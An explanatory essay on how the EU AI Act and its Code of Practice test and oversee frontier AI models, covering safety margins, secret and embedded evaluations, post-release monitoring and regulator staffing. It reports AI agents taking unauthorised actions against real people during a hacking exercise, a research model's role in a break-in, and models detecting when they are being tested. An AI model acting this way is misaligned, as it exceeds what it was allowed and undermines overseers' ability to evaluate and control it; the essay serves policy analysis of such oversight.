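In Transformer's version of the compute filter, regulators would restrict a model only on the basis of capability tests, and would raise the compute threshold if a whole generation of models proved harmless. The main objection is that a dangerous model below the threshold would escape testing. Transformer's reply borrows from drafts of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. Transformer admits this is "a bit of a fudge", since somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do. An inexpensive benchmark might be good enough for this, because a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary examination or, at worst, a missed one that the regulator could still order.

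The Code's drafters added a safety margin, so a company must act before its model reaches the dangerous level. The margin allows for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete 50 of 100 attack tasks, and the company expects better tools to add 15 points within a year of release. A model with a true success rate of 35% should then count as dangerous. By chance, it would score 27 or less in about 6% of tests, so the company could act at a score of 28.

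Developers might then aim just below 28 instead of 50, but that does less harm, because a model that scores 27 is probably still well short of the dangerous level. A stronger objection is that nobody knows how wide the margin should be. The harness that Strands Agents built for Claude Opus 5 added about 70 points on ARC-AGI-3, far more than a margin of 15 would cover. The Code addresses this by also requiring strong testing, with tools and effort that match those of the relevant attackers, so that the margin has to cover only what the testers missed.

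### Who runs the tests

The EPA can look for defeat devices using driving cycles that manufacturers have not seen, and the Code gives outside evaluators some of the same protection. Companies may not store or analyse the questions and answers from an evaluator's tests without permission, nor train on them.

A company could fairly object that it cannot check a secret test for faults, since nobody could have found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified without seeing them. Evaluators can largely answer this objection by announcing the kind of task and the scoring method in advance, then showing the company the tasks afterwards and retiring them. This is expensive because they can use each test only once. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested, so evaluators would need to vary how realistic the tasks look.

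*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which most experts agreed that independent audits before release would reduce each risk they were asked about, with agreement ranging from 62 to 87%. Almost all thought such audits were technically feasible.

Since then, some evaluators have begun working inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential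 information and ask for delays. The Code generally limits publication delays to 30 business days for evaluators who test a model after its release.

An evaluator inside the company can see things that no test of a finished model would show, such as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, which was visible in the training process. The main objection is that the evaluator depends on the company. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but examiners work for the supervisor, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. METR can reply that its freedom to publish makes it risky for the company to apply pressure. That helps against a company that wants a good report, but it doesn't stop a company from ending the arrangement. A law could remove this dependence by requiring companies to give access and letting a regulator choose the evaluator.

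### After the model is released

AI has no equivalent of the fuel meters in European cars, so the Code lists substitutes, including user reports, rewards for people who find faults, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe.

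Monitoring does not have to catch every misuse to be useful, although critics can object that serious misuse is rare and hidden, and that a company cannot watch an open model that people run on their own machines. If tests suggested that a model gave novices no practical help, but the logs show novices succeeding with it, the tests were wrong. The Code requires a company to revise its report when such evidence undermines the validity of its tests outside the test environment.

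In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in rare cases. A fixed schedule would make the rules predictable. Tests may need to change sooner, since a leading model needed six months to finish ARC-AGI-3. They can change without a revision of the text because the Code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations rather than naming a benchmark. Companies must also review their own frameworks every year. The drawback of this flexibility is that companies and the AI Office can disagree about what the state of the art is.

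The same experts wanted a quick and reliable way for developers to contest the compute presumption. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and feared that a fixed threshold would soon catch hundreds of models. Under the Act, the provider has to make the case, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". But a low score is easy to produce and is only a lower bound on a model's ability. The Commission could require a provider to base its case on the best results anyone has obtained with the model, including outside evaluators.

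### Staff and access

All these proposals need people who can judge a technical argument. The AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff, was adding 38 people in July, according to Fortune (2026). The Code's drafters had asked for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They thought pay and slow recruitment mattered as much as staff numbers, and pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which hires specialists from the leading companies although it has no law to enforce.

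Before August 2026 the EU also depended on companies' goodwill to see their models. Its cybersecurity agency got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release, but got access to Anthropic's Mythos only five months after its announcement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

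### Does testing before release fall under the Act?

An AI agent can cause damage while it is being evaluated, unlike a car tested on rollers. Britain's institute ran a simulated hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, some aimed at real people and organisations, according to a report carried by Euronext. The agents used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

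The AI Act may not apply at that stage. It excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, reads this exclusion as lasting until the model is deployed, even if only within the company. It thinks there is a case for applying the Act after that point, even if the public never gets the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also helps the companies, because it leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

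The July break-in at Hugging Face made this a practical dispute. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that models used only inside a company may still fall under the Act, and notes that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model OpenAI used only internally. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the exemption cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment.

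The companies seem to have the better reading of the text for a model that never leaves the laboratory. Their case is weaker for Sol, which also took part, if it was already on sale in Europe at the time. Starting at release is also awkward for a law about dangerous capabilities, because a company's most capable models may be ones that only it uses. The Code calls for signatories to assess risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

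The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.
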